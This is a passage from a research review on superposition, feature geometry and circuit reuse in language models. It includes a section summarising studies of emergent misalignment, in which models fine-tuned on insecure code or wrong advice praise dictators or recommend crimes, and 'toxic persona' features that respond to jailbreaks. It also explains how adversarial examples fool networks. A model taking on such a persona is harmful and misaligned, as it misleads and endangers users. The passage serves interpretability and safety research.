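Evidence from inside the network is more indirect. Gurnee and colleagues (2023), whose work Shi and colleagues review, found neurons in early layers that responded to a particular compound word but also to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the summed activations of three such neurons distinguished it almost perfectly from other combinations of the same words. This is consistent with superposition, but the experiment did not test whether the layer had more features than neurons. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) tests a different prediction of superposition. A network that computes with features in superposition has to suppress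 interference while preserving real signals, so it should respond differently to disturbances along feature directions than to disturbances along other directions. The models did respond distinctively to disturbances along some candidate feature directions, but not along random ones.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) revise the toy model's account of interference. They trained the same kind of network to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. Real words are correlated, and the network placed related words such as "December" and "Christmas" near each other, so each helped to reconstruct the other. Such interference adds to the signal, whereas in the original toy model it was mostly noise to remove.

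This benefit depends on familiar contexts. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members were easier to reconstruct in passages about music than alone. The network could barely recover "Beatles" by itself, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of test passages that contained it. Prieto and colleagues note that interference lines up less well with the signal when correlations differ from those in the training data. A network that represents a word well in its usual setting might therefore represent it poorly in a new one.

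Overlap may also help transfer directly. Suppose that training makes a later neuron respond to feature i by adding αWᵢ to its weights. Its response to feature j then changes by

α (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)

If the directions are at right angles, nothing carries over. If they overlap, the neuron also responds to j without having trained on it, which helps when the features are related and causes errors when they are not. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence from a small set of features, checked against human ratings, that language models align related features instead of keeping them as far apart as possible. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) adds that interference between two features depends on how often and how strongly they are active together, as well as on the angle between them.

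None of this establishes that superposition improves generalisation overall. Shi and colleagues found no general result showing that it does in the literature they surveyed, either for ordinary test data or for out-of-distribution inputs. The toy models suggest that the effect on generalisation depends on which features a network stores and which combinations appear in its inputs.

### Why neurons and heads are poor units for explaining transfer

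If features overlap, two circuits can share neurons without sharing features. In the pentagon, a feature uses both dimensions unless it lines up with one of them. Comparing the dimensions used by two such features would give a Jaccard overlap of 1, even though the features are unrelated. Ablation has the same problem, because removing a neuron that carries one feature for French and another for computer code would harm both tasks, even if neither task used the other's feature.

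Networks can share neurons for computation as well as storage. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute values of a list of features, which normally takes two neurons per feature:

absolute value of x = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

When features were sparse and there were too few neurons for each feature to have its own, the network still performed the computation by using the same neurons for several features. A neuron in two circuits could therefore have the same function in both or a different function in each.

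Neurons are sometimes useful units of analysis. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the compressed layer of their toy model, some neurons represented just one feature, especially at low sparsity, and the same network could also contain neurons that represented several. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. By contrast, rotating all the vectors in the residual stream, together with the weights that read and write them, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so a single dimension of the stream has no special meaning.

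Attention heads are larger than neurons but have a similar problem. A head in GPT-2 reads and writes through 64 dimensions, which in superposition could carry many more than 64 features. If the same head matters for translation and for copying names, it may carry a feature that both tasks need or different features for each. Shared heads and neurons still matter, because further training on one task can change how they work on the other. But to explain what transfers, researchers need to know which features the tasks share. They try to recover features with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into more directions than the activations have dimensions, with only a few directions active at once.

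Superposition can also be hard to notice on a narrow set of inputs. In one of their larger toy models, Elhage and colleagues found that features which often occurred together were nearly at right angles, even though the network as a whole was in superposition. If real models behave the same way, a circuit could look free of interference on the task where researchers found it but not on inputs with a wider mix of features.

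## Unwanted transfer from shared parts

When several behaviours depend on the same direction or component, training that alters one behaviour by changing that shared part can alter the others too. The clearest cases in large models come from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.

### A narrow lesson that spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that contained security flaws. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when answering questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Nadaf notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same flawed code as material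 for a security course.

The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

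The group also used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives only a score for each. Rewarding wrong answers also caused misalignment. A score carries much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the training drew on something the model already represented.

### Overlap with harmful features

One explanation is interference between features with overlapping directions. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, start by writing an activation h as a sum of feature directions dᵢ, each multiplied by the strength fᵢ of that feature:

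h ≈ sum over i of fᵢ dᵢ

Suppose that fine-tuning on insecure code moves the activation along the direction of an insecure-code feature, by an amount α:

Δh ≈ α d_insecure

The strength of any other feature j then changes by

Δfⱼ ≈ dⱼ · Δh ≈ α (dⱼ · d_insecure)

The dot product of two directions of length 1 is their cosine similarity. If fine-tuning strengthens the insecure-code feature by 5, a toxic feature with a similarity of 0.2 to it rises by 1, and one with a similarity of 0.05 rises by 0.25. If later layers filter out values below 0.5, only the first change affects the model's behaviour.

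The proportionality follows from the assumption that fine-tuning moves activations along a single feature. Whether harmful features lie close to the feature for insecure code has to be tested empirically. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that they might, because online discussions of bad coding practice often contain heated or abusive language, and features that occur together tend to be near each other in a network.

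They tested this on five open models. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 100 features most associated with insecure code, with secure code and with toxic text, then averaged the highest similarities between the code features and the toxic ones. They also fine-tuned each model on both kinds of code and counted its misaligned answers to eight questions.

| Model | Similarity to toxic features: secure code | Similarity to toxic features: insecure code | Misaligned answers after secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code |
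|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

In every model, the insecure-code features were closer to the toxic features than the secure-code features were. The similarities for secure code are near chance, since the closest of 100 random directions in a stream the size of Gemma-2 2B's would have a similarity of about 0.05. Wrong advice on health, careers and law gave similarities of 0.25 to 0.28 in Gemma-2 2B and produced three to four times as many misaligned answers as insecure code did.

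However, similarity does not predict the amount of misalignment well, and the correlation across all five models is close to zero. The two fall together within the Gemma family, but Llama has the highest similarity and fewer misaligned answers than three of the other models. Secure code is also a problem for the explanation. Its features are no closer to the toxic ones in Gemma-2 2B than in the 27B model, yet it led to 56 misaligned answers in the 2B model and none in the 27B.

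Minegishi and colleagues also used similarity to filter training data. They mixed secure and insecure examples and removed the half closest to toxic features, which reduced the number of misaligned answers from 87 to 57. Removing a random half left 84, and removing the half that a language model judged worst left 59. This result is useful in practice but is weak evidence about the mechanism, because the filter probably removed mostly insecure examples, which should reduce misalignment whatever its cause. They acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational, because they did not move features closer together or further apart to see whether misalignment changed.

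### Persona features

Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which fine-tuning strengthens a few features that represent kinds of character. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o and searched it in three steps:

1. Run the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and pick the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most.
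2. Steer the original model with each feature, by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations, and check whether misalignment appears.
3. Steer the fine-tuned models the opposite way and check whether misalignment declines.

They focused on the ten features with the strongest effects. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. It also responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions), especially those that ask the model to play a role. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

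On this account, the model learned from its original training text to represent many characters. A character who gives bad advice makes the wrong answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, so training strengthens the features for that character. That character also behaves badly in other situations, so the model does too. Some models that Wang and colleagues had trained with reinforcement learning mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning, which fits this account.

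The ten features have different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature did produce factual errors. Training on obviously wrong advice activated features for sarcasm, while training on subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement.

The toxic persona feature's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

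The change was also easy to reverse. After further training on 120 examples of secure code, the model gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. Training on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, although the original bad examples had all been code. Good behaviour can therefore also spread from a narrow set of examples.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, later found similar features in four open models. Steering single features induced misalignment in up to 62% of answers. The researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning can also weaken helpful features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an "assistant persona" feature whose activation fell more than any other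 feature's in misaligned models. Strengthening it again reduced misalignment to below 1%.

### Telling the two explanations apart

In both explanations, the harmful features exist before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning strengthens them. Both could be right, since a persona feature might be one of the features that overlap with those for insecure code. Wang and colleagues found that the directions of their ten features were more similar to one another than the directions of random features are, so strengthening one would probably strengthen others.

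The explanations differ on why the harmful features grow. If overlap is the cause, they grow whether or not they help with the training task, and harmless features that overlap with those for insecure code should grow too. If personas are the cause, the harmful features grow because they help the model predict the training answers, so the effect should depend on what those answers imply about the person giving them.

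The security-course experiment favours the persona explanation. The code is the same in both versions, so overlap alone would predict the same side effects, unless the framing changes which features the training strengthens. But the result may not hold for every model. Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and in the first training step, plain insecure code pushed the model slightly more towards misaligned answers than the educational version did. After 375 steps, however, the models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers more often (4.5–8.0% of the time) than those trained on plain insecure code (1.8–5.2%).

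Nadaf also looked for personas before any fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, once with an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once with one that described the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the residual stream reflected only the description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of this difference. The subspaces spanned by these directions overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would.

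Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is good evidence that the model already had a shared representation that fine-tuning could use, though the result comes from a single model.

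The intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data, as one would expect if giving reckless advice is part of the persona. But Nadaf measured both the narrow and the broad behaviour with the same alignment ratings, so anything that made all the answers look better would produce the same result.

### Blocking the features during training

A more selective test comes from Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad financial advice while penalising changes to just 20 features, which they had selected by steering in both directions, much as Wang and colleagues did. The model minimises

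total loss = task loss + λ × blocking loss

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the blocking loss is the average over tokens of

ReLU(current activation − activation in the original model)²

If a feature's activation was 1.0 in the original model and is now 1.5, the penalty is 0.25. If it is now 0.8, there is no penalty. For features whose activation falls with misalignment, the penalty applies to decreases instead of increases.

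Without blocking, 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The rate fell to 21% with λ at 1,000 and to 2.8% with λ at 100,000, but at the higher value 12% of the answers were incoherent. Freezing all the layers after the blocked one worked better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% while incoherence stayed close to its normal level.

Blocking the same 20 features, all found using financial advice, also reduced misalignment when Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned the model on other subjects. Averaged over six subjects, one setting reduced misalignment by 93%, but it made 2.7 percentage points more answers incoherent and reduced performance on the narrow task by about 4%. The best variant reduced misalignment by 98%. Blocking random features did not help, so the benefit depends on which features the penalty covers.

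These results show that the selected features cause much of the spread of misalignment, and that the same features are responsible across different subjects. They don't show why fine-tuning strengthens the features, because blocking them would reduce the spread under either explanation. The model still learned to give bad financial advice with the features blocked, so it evidently did not need to strengthen them to learn the task. This is consistent with the strengthening being a by-product, but using the persona features could also be just the easiest of several ways to learn the task.

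When training continued beyond one pass through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three possible explanations: the features had changed their meaning, later layers were bypassing the block, or the model had started to use other features in the same or earlier layers. Freezing the later layers did not prevent the return, which counts against the second explanation. Patching in the original model's activations at the blocked layer removed the misalignment, so the relevant information was already present at that layer.

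A new search then found other features at that layer that could also steer misalignment. Blocking these together with the original 20 kept the rate lower. The third reason is therefore the most likely. Training used the original 20 features when they were available but relied on others when those were blocked, which limits what any short list of features can explain.

How the block works also matters. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) that steered a model away from the persona direction throughout fine-tuning, instead of only preventing an increase. Misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They suggest that the training compensated for the steering.

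### When two tasks share components

Ordinary fine-tuning can also damage unrelated skills, and shared components might explain which skills suffer. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They used four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, and two datasets for each of three kinds of task: judging whether a review is positive, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. They fine-tuned each model on one dataset at a time and tested it on the four datasets of the other two kinds, which gave 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks.

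For each dataset, they used attribution patching to find the 400 most important connections between components. They measured overlap as the share of these connections that two tasks have in common. An overlap of 40% means 160 shared connections, which is a Jaccard overlap of 0.25.

Fine-tuning on one task generally reduced performance on the other, and Li and colleagues report that pairs with more overlap lost more. They give a correlation of 0.5 for GPT-2 Small and positive correlations for the other three models. But their results for individual pairs do not consistently support this. Linear correlations calculated from those results are about 0.55 for Qwen2-0.5B and 0.25 for Llama-3.2-1B, but roughly zero for GPT-2 Small and −0.3 for Llama-2-7B. In Llama-2-7B, the pair with the largest loss, 88%, had an overlap of only 3.5%, while another pair with an overlap of 44.5% lost less than 1%.

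Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues froze the components that two tasks shared and fine-tuned only the rest of the model on the first task. In all nine cases they report, from two of the models, performance on the second task was 2% to 84% better than after normal fine-tuning. Changes to the shared components therefore probably caused some of the damage. However, freezing any large part of a model leaves less of it free to change, which could also reduce the damage. Freezing the same number of unshared components would show how much of the benefit comes from the sharing.

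The same study shows that overlap does not determine whether transfer is harmful. When the two datasets were of the same kind, fine-tuning on one improved performance on the other in 23 of 24 cases. In GPT-2 Small, the overlap for these pairs was 37–47%, not much more than the 31–43% for dissimilar tasks. In Llama-2-7B, training on one set of reviews improved performance on the other by 89%, though the overlap was only 8%. The effect of transfer seems to depend more on what the tasks require of the shared parts than on how many parts they share.

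These comparisons cover only three kinds of task and fairly small models, and they count whole attention heads and MLP blocks instead of features.

### Inputs that fool separately trained networks

Interference can cause errors without any further training. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a network misclassify it, although a person would still classify it correctly. Other networks, even ones trained separately, often misclassify the same input. Researchers call this transferability, but the term refers to a weakness that networks share, not to a network applying what it learned on one input to another.

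Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. If many features overlap slightly with a target feature, a small change to each can add up to a large change in the target. For example, if 50 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with the target, raising each by 0.1 raises the target by 0.5. Biases that suppress ordinary interference may not suppress this much interference, because so many overlapping features rarely rise together in normal inputs.

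Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy models that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. Models with more superposition were generally easier to fool with adversarial examples, though vulnerability dipped where features formed opposite pairs. Conversely, training the models to resist adversarial examples reduced superposition.

In ResNet18, an image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training affects superposition. They couldn't test the reverse, because nobody has a way to control superposition in a real network. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. Strong adversarial examples also activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage of the network as normal images did. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that these measures are indirect and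 that other causes may contribute.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues investigate why separate networks share these weaknesses. They trained small networks with fewer dimensions than classes to identify which class had the most evidence in an input. They then used the overlaps between class directions to calculate which small change to the input should be most effective at causing an error. A standard search found almost the same changes, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When every class had its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

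Only the overlaps matter in this calculation. If two networks arrange their features in the same way, except for a rotation of the whole space, the same inputs will fool both. Correlations in the training data can produce such matching arrangements. Stevinson and colleagues varied these correlations and counted how often an adversarial example made for one network also fooled another:

| Correlations in the training data | Arrangement of features in separately trained networks | Success on the other network |
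|---|---|---|
| None | varies widely | 5% |
| Between pairs of classes | partly the same | 33% |
| Across all classes | nearly identical | 98% |

Image classifiers showed a similar pattern. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output. When this layer had two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps between class directions correlated with the effects of adversarial changes on classes other than the original and the target at 0.89, compared with 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. Separately trained classifiers had similar overlaps, probably because they had learned from the same images and some classes look alike.

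Stevinson and colleagues concede that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. A network without it could still be vulnerable, for example because it relies on predictive but fragile patterns in the data. They expect superposition to matter most where a network has little room for its features, and perhaps to be only a secondary cause elsewhere.

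## Circuits reused between different tasks

If two tasks depend on the same parts of a model, those parts may do the same job in both, a different job in each, or a job that nearly every task needs. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to work out what the parts do in one task and then test them in another. They usually start with the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of picking the name that was not repeated.

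### How GPT-2 Small finds the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and in 99.3% of such sentences it gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one. The group attributed this to 26 heads, which work in four main steps:

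1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position, 4, into the residual stream.
2. Induction heads at the second "John" supply the same information by another route. A previous-token head has written "preceded by John" at "went", so the induction heads attend there.
3. At the final "to", inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and bring the information about the repetition to the final position.
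4. Mover heads at the final position look for names and copy whatever they attend to. The information from the inhibition heads enters their queries and lowers the scores for "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

Suppose that "Mary" and the first "John" would otherwise have the same attention score. If the inhibition lowers the score for that "John" by 2, "Mary" gets e² (about 7.4) times as much attention as "John".

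The same induction head can copy a token in one task and signal a position in another. In the earlier examples, an induction head that attended to "went" would promote "went" as the next word. In this circuit, its output mainly gives the later heads the position of the first "John". When Wang and colleagues patched in the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads from sentences with different position information, the preference for "Mary" fell almost as much as when they patched the inhibition heads. Patching in the output from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

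The researchers found the circuit by working backwards from the logits with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's effect on chosen later components while keeping its effect on other heads fixed. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits and found the mover heads. Then they looked for heads that affect the mover heads' queries and found the inhibition heads. They repeated this process to find earlier heads. They also found negative mover heads, which lower the logit of any name they attend to, perhaps to stop the model from being too confident.

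On its own, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's average preference for the right name, but it is not a complete explanation. Ablating all the mover heads reduced the preference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. An automated search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. The analysis also leaves out the MLP blocks, although the model cannot do the task if all the blocks after the first are removed.

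### The same heads in a task about colours

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for this circuit in Colored Objects, a task with very different wording. A typical prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, then asks for the colour of the pencil. A solved example comes first, so that the model always answers with one of the three colours.

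GPT-2 Small did poorly on this task, so they used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. They first confirmed that it has an IOI circuit much like the one in the smaller model. GPT-2 Medium preferred the right name in every IOI sentence, but it chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three colours.

Path patching revealed a similar sequence of steps in the two tasks:

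| Step | IOI | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token and induction heads detect a repetition | "John" | "pencil" |
| Other heads bring the information to the final position | inhibition heads: avoid "John" | content-gatherer heads: the question is about the pencil |
| Mover heads copy one of the options | "Mary" | "blue" |

The main difference is in the middle step. A repeated name in IOI is the wrong answer, whereas the repeated object in Colored Objects identifies the right answer. Merullo and colleagues tested the role of the content-gatherer heads by stopping them from attending to the relevant words in the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, close to guessing, but stayed at about 50% when they did the same to random heads in the same layers.

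The top 2% of heads at each step counted as part of the circuit. Of the 32 heads in at least one of the IOI and Colored Objects circuits, 25 were in both, a Jaccard overlap of 0.78. The IOI circuit also had three inhibition heads and a negative mover head, and the Colored Objects circuit had three content-gatherer heads.

Some pairs of tasks overlap less. Merullo and colleagues also studied a task in which the model completes the year a war ended so that it falls after the year the war began. Of the 18 components in that circuit, three were also in the IOI circuit and four in the Colored Objects circuit (Jaccard overlaps of about 0.07 and 0.1). The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the circuit for years relies heavily on MLP blocks, which the analysis of the other two tasks left out. A circuit for naming capital cities shared four of its seven mover heads with the circuits for both main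 tasks, but little else.

The high overlap may also be specific to GPT-2 Medium. In a preliminary analysis of larger versions, Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on the logits in each task. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Several of the top IOI heads in GPT-2 XL still acted as mover heads on Colored Objects, but they were not among the most important heads for that task. A larger model has more heads that can perform the same function, so two tasks may use the same method without relying mainly on the same heads.

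### Repairing the circuit

GPT-2 Medium always chose one of the three colours but often the wrong one, so its mover heads evidently had trouble selecting among them. In IOI, the inhibition heads solve this problem. On Colored Objects they were active, but they attended to all three colours and the answer to the solved example, so they did not single out the wrong options. The negative mover head attended mostly to the first token of the prompt, which usually means that a head is idle.

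Merullo and colleagues therefore made these heads behave as they do in IOI. They forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. This change to four heads raised accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7% without causing any new errors. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%.

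The researchers used the correct answer to decide where the heads should attend, so the repair is a test of the circuit, not a way to make the model better at new questions. The result for the negative mover head is less surprising, because that head directly lowers the logit of any word it attends to. The inhibition heads act mainly through other heads, so if they work as they do in IOI, changing them should make the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours. The mover heads' attention to the wrong colours did fall, by 8.7% on average, while their attention to the right colour stayed high or rose. Their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

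The repair is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the 78% overlap, because two circuits can contain the same heads without those heads interacting in the same way. The repair tested a prediction from IOI about heads that were not helping with Colored Objects at all, and the prediction could have failed. Forcing other heads to attend to the wrong colours would show how much of the improvement depends on choosing these particular heads.

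The experiment also suggests why a model may have a useful mechanism but fail to apply it to a new task. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the information about which object the question concerns reaches the inhibition heads too late. The content-gatherer heads are mostly in layers 11 to 13, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the inhibition heads may run before the information is ready. Transfer may therefore require both the right parts and earlier parts that give them the right input in time.

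### Numerals, number words and months

In IOI and Colored Objects, the model has to choose among words in the prompt. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, studied tasks whose answers are not in the prompt. GPT-2 Small had to continue sequences of numerals, number words or months spread over short sentences. For example, given three people born in February, March and April, it had to predict that the next was born in May.

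The circuits for all three kinds of sequence shared a small group of components. An early head detects members of a sequence that are in order. In a prompt with months in order and numerals in random order, this head connected the months to one another but not the numerals. A second head passes the information to the final position, and a third attends to the most recent member. The MLP block in the same layer as the third head then seems to be mainly responsible for finding the next member. Before that block, the model usually predicts the most recent member again. Ablating any one of the three heads reduced performance by 28–73%, depending on the head and the type of sequence, and ablating the MLP block reduced it by more than 90%.

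The third head also seems to represent order in a way that is not specific to months. Given "August", it promotes "eighth" and "ninth" instead of "September".

Lan and colleagues then ran each task on the circuits for the others, with everything outside the circuit ablated. The table gives the preference for the right answer as a percentage of the full model's:

| Circuit | Numerals | Number words | Months |
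|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| IOI | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The circuits for numerals and number words carry over fully to months, but the circuit for months only partly carries over to the other two. Number words seem to need the most components, and their circuit contains all but one of the heads in the numerals circuit. The IOI circuit fails on every type of sequence, even though it includes all the MLP blocks. So the components that any language task would need don't fully explain why the sequence circuits work on one another's tasks.

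Lan and colleagues found heads with similar roles in Llama-2-7B and tested how widely the model depends on its sequence circuits. They ablated the heads of one circuit at a time, roughly 80 to 90 of the model's 1,024. The model then failed on 92–100% of prompts that asked it to count in steps of up to 100 or to add or subtract two-digit numbers. When they ablated 100 random heads instead, it failed on 3–33%. They concluded that the model uses shared circuits to continue sequences and do arithmetic. But random heads are a weak comparison, because the model might need the circuit heads for almost any task.

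### Parts that every task needs

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) made a stricter comparison, between a task's own circuit and the circuits for other tasks. The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard sets of school science questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters each.

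For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they ranked a model's attention heads and MLP blocks and took the top 10% as the circuit for that example. The task circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They then measured two properties. The first is consistency, or how much of each example's circuit also belongs to the task circuit:

reuse = average over examples of (components in both the example's circuit and the task circuit / components in the example's circuit)

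The second is specificity, or whether a task depends on its own circuit more than on the circuits for other tasks:

specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating the other tasks' circuits

If ablating the addition circuit reduces accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and ablating the other circuits reduces it by 59 on average, the gap is 1 point.

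Li and Subramani repeated all this with individual MLP neurons in place of whole components, and with two ways of ranking the parts. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) is attribution patching that averages the slope over several points between the normal and corrupted inputs. Relevance patching (RelP) uses a modified slope instead. The table gives the median reuse and the average gap:

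| Parts | Ranking method | Reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The circuits made of whole components were consistent, but ablating another task's circuit did about as much damage as ablating the task's own. The 5.4-point gap for RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of about 13 points, while the gaps in the other three were close to zero. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zeros gave similar results.

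The main reason is that the circuits consist largely of the same MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks, although MLP blocks make up only about 4% of the model's components. High overlap was almost unavoidable in Gemma 2 2B, because each example's circuit had 24 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks when ranked with EAP-IG, and the model has only 26 MLP blocks. Ablating so many of them would probably disable the model for any task. But the gaps were just as small in the Llama and Qwen models, where two tasks shared a little under half of the components in either circuit.

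Addition was an exception among the six tasks. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components that belonged to the addition circuit and not to another task's, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25% on average. For each of the other five tasks, ablating the components outside the shared core hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. Addition therefore seems to depend on some components of its own as well as on the shared ones.

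The result for neurons was the opposite, with circuits for different tasks barely overlapping, except for the two sets of science questions. Ablating a task's own neuron circuit hurt performance on that task far more than ablating another task's circuit. But few neurons recurred across examples of the same task. In Gemma 2 2B, each example's circuit contained about 24,000 neurons, while the average task circuit contained about 2,200.

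A model may solve different examples by the same method even when measured reuse is low. Li and Subramani also ran the tests on features from sparse autoencoders in Gemma 2 2B, and these behaved much like neurons. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI sentences did not affect accuracy, whereas ablating each sentence's own top features made the right name far less probable. They concluded that the recurring features represent the wording of the prompt, while the features that select the name differ from sentence to sentence. The model may apply the same procedure to different features when the names change, and counting shared features would not detect this.

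### What overlap says about a shared algorithm

These results make shared components weaker evidence of a shared algorithm. Circuits found with EAP-IG for two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, even though most of the tasks were largely unrelated. The same overlap between two related tasks would therefore be no evidence that they share an algorithm. Superposition weakens this evidence further, because one component can carry different features for different tasks.

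Overlap also depends on the ranking method. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP produced for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, less than the EAP-IG circuits for different tasks did. An overlap is therefore informative only when compared with the overlap between unrelated tasks analysed in the same way.

Li and Subramani apply this criticism to both earlier studies, which they think cannot distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. This is a serious problem for the ablations in Llama-2-7B, which were compared only with random heads. It affects Merullo and colleagues less. The overlap of 0.78 they found was much higher than the overlap with the task about years. It also concerned attention heads, whereas most of the general-purpose components that Li and Subramani found were MLP blocks. Most importantly, general usefulness would not explain why changing the inhibition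 heads moved the mover heads' attention away from the wrong colours.

However, the algorithm that IOI and Colored Objects share may be quite general, since earlier heads single out one of several options and mover heads copy it. Li and Subramani acknowledge that such reuse could help models generalise, because a model that can apply the same operations to new material does not have to relearn them. Low specificity may therefore help transfer, even though it makes it harder to edit one behaviour without affecting others.

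### Structural and functional overlap

How much two tasks appear to share depends on whether we count components or the connections between them. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares the circuits that language models use for different rating tasks. For every pair of tasks, the overlap in components is well above the overlap in connections, so the tasks use many of the same components but connect them in partly different ways.

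Even an exact count of shared connections measures only structural overlap. Researchers measure functional overlap, or how well the circuit for one task can perform another, by the circuit's faithfulness on the second task. Lan and colleagues' table is an early example of this test. The two measures can give different results. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compares circuits for grammatical and other knowledge of language itself with circuits for tasks that merely use language. The circuits rarely overlap structurally, and most of the overlap consists of MLP blocks. But by the functional measure, the circuits for knowledge of language are more similar to one another than to the other circuits.

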